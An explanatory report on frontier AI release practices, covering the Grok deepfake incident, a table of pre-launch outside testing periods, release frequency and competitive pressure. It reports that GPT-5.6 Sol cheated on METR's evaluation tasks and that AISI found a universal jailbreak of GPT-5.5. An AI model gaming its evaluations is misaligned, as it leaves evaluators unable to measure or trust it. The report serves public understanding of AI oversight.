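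Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot Grok to edit photographs of real women, putting them in bikinis and sexual poses. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and The New York Times (2026) estimated that at least 1.8 million of them probably contained sexualised imagery of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. About 23,000 of these depicted children, according to MLex's *X's Grok chatbot generated 3 million sexualized deepfakes in 11 days* (2026).

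Malaysia restricted Grok nationwide on 12 January, the same day that the British regulator Ofcom announced a formal investigation into X (Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026)). X said it had taken measures against sexualized image edits, but Ofcom continued its investigation. Ofcom can fine X up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*.

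The legal risk lasted longer than the burst of images. In April, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported that SpaceX, xAI's owner, had warned investors that it could lose access to markets because of the investigations. But the company was still releasing new models in July. The failure lay in what the company allowed the tool to do. More months of testing were hardly necessary to find the problem, since anyone could find it by asking for such a picture.

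OpenAI released GPT-5.5 that April with a risk that outsiders couldn't assess. AISI had needed only six hours of expert work to find a *universal jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards that works across many kinds of harmful request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Transformer reports that AISI could not properly test the final safeguards. A few more days of testing might have shown whether the fix worked.

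While Anthropic was preparing Fable 5, more than 1,000 hours of outside testing found no universal jailbreak, according to ITPro. Longer testing might not have prevented the government's June order, which Anthropic says concerned a technique that exposed only minor flaws.

### How long outsiders get to test

Developers often give outside organisations a model to test shortly before launch. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen used Claude to collect the published testing periods from developers' system cards and evaluators' reports, then checked a sample. The last row comes from Ticong (2026), *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

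| Model | Launch | Outside testers | Time before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Invited experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | Invited experts | About 2.5 months |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
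| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | AISI | None |

Testing periods shortened most in 2024, between GPT-4o and o1-preview. Since then, OpenAI's have risen to three weeks and fallen back to about one, while Anthropic's have stayed at about a week or less. The 2024 drop may be exaggerated, because the two earliest figures cover long periods in which experts tried successive versions, while the later ones cover a single organisation's work. Developers also published no testing period for many models.

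Most of these tests were shorter than the EU's code of practice recommends, which is at least 20 working days for most serious risks. METR's test of GPT-5 came closest, since METR first received a version four weeks before launch. Apollo Research got its first version of Claude Opus 4.6 12 days before launch and declined to give a formal assessment, because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop.

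The lack of an AISI test of Mythos 5.1 matters because AISI's earlier findings had led Anthropic to change its safeguards. METR did examine Fable 5.1, which has the same underlying model, and Anthropic says METR's findings on AI research ability agreed with its own.

Some problems would remain no matter how many days were added for testing. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, but the model cheated on the tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these a robust measurement. It added that checking whether a model has merely learned to evade a company's monitoring requires deep access to internal systems, which an ordinary pre-launch test doesn't provide.

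Releases have become much more frequent. *The Release Clock* (Segreto, 2026) counts 67 major releases by seven developers between March 2023 and mid-July 2026.

| Average days between releases | All seven developers | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 38 | – | – |
| 2024 | 29 | 103 | 116 |
| 2025 | 14 | 52 | 55 |
| 2026, to mid-July | 8 | 35 | 29 |

The count omits Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, and lists no other frontier language model from Meta after April 2025. Segreto also attributes part of the change to new competitors and to companies releasing smaller updates, which may need less testing.

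Test periods have not shrunk as much as these intervals, mainly because they were already short. Between 2025 and 2026 Anthropic's average interval nearly halved, while the time given to outside testers went from about a week to between three working days and a week. The faster pace is a bigger problem for the evaluators, because they have more models to test at once. An organisation that spent 20 working days, or four weeks, on every model would have had an average of less than one model to test at a time in 2023 and three or four in 2026.

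### Whether one release hastens the next

Developers have said that rivals' releases make them hurry. After ChatGPT appeared, Google executives planned to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept in releasing AI. In an interview on 7 February 2023, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know "we made them dance". The fear of being second predates ChatGPT, as the search researcher Chirag Shah had already said after Galactica that big companies feel they must release such systems because "otherwise someone else might" (Hasnain, 2022).

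OpenAI released its o3-mini model on 31 January 2025, roughly when it had planned. Sam Altman had said on 17 January, before DeepSeek released R1, that o3-mini would come out in a couple of weeks. R1 may have brought other OpenAI products forward, since Altman wrote a week after its release that the company would "pull up some releases".

Competition can also weaken a developer's promises. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outran its ability to control them, a change reported in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company argued that a developer that paused alone could leave less careful ones to set the pace.

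Clusters of launches are weaker evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced new or updated models in the first week of September 2026, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But if major releases came at random every eight days on average, a week with four or more would occur about once every year and a half, even if no company reacted to another.

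Developers can still resist the pressure to release early. OpenAI slowed work on Astra in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, even though Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described the company as already behind its rivals' pace. In late September it cancelled the release of another model over safety concerns, according to Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). But selected customers got Astra less than four weeks after OpenAI announced the slowdown.

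### The case for early, gradual release

Altman argued in February 2023 that developers should release increasingly powerful AI gradually. He said this would let people and institutions learn what the systems do, adapt to them and write rules while the stakes were still fairly low, and let developers correct their mistakes. Microsoft made the practical part of this argument after Bing's first week, writing that improving such a product "can't be done solely in the lab".

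Users exposed the faults in Bing and GPT-4o within about a week of release. Microsoft had already worked with Bing's model for months, and OpenAI's trial of the GPT-4o update had appeared successful. Both companies could respond within days because the models ran on their own servers. Meta could not have recalled Galactica's weights in the same way, and X could not undo the spread of images that people had already seen and copied.

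Releasing a model in stages limits the damage while the developer learns. When Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview, it said it hoped to offer similar capabilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, as it recalled at Fable 5's launch. OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations at the government's request, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. It opened the model to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, in *AISN #77*). OpenAI gave businesses GPT-6 Astra first so that they could fix weaknesses in their software (Semafor, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026). However, a small first group is less likely to run into rare faults, especially if it consists of security professionals who use the model for one kind of work.

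OpenAI also argues that wide access can make others safer. Its tests suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing software flaws than at exploiting them in real attacks, so defenders could repair their systems before attackers had better models. The company warned that this opportunity may narrow. The benefit also depends on how quickly defenders make repairs, which was the bottleneck when Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview.

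There is less evidence that early release gives society more time to adapt. People get to know each model sooner, but if its release makes rivals hurry, more powerful models also arrive sooner. If an early launch introduces the public to chatbots a year sooner but also brings the next, more dangerous generation forward by a year, people have no more time to prepare for that generation than if the developer had waited.
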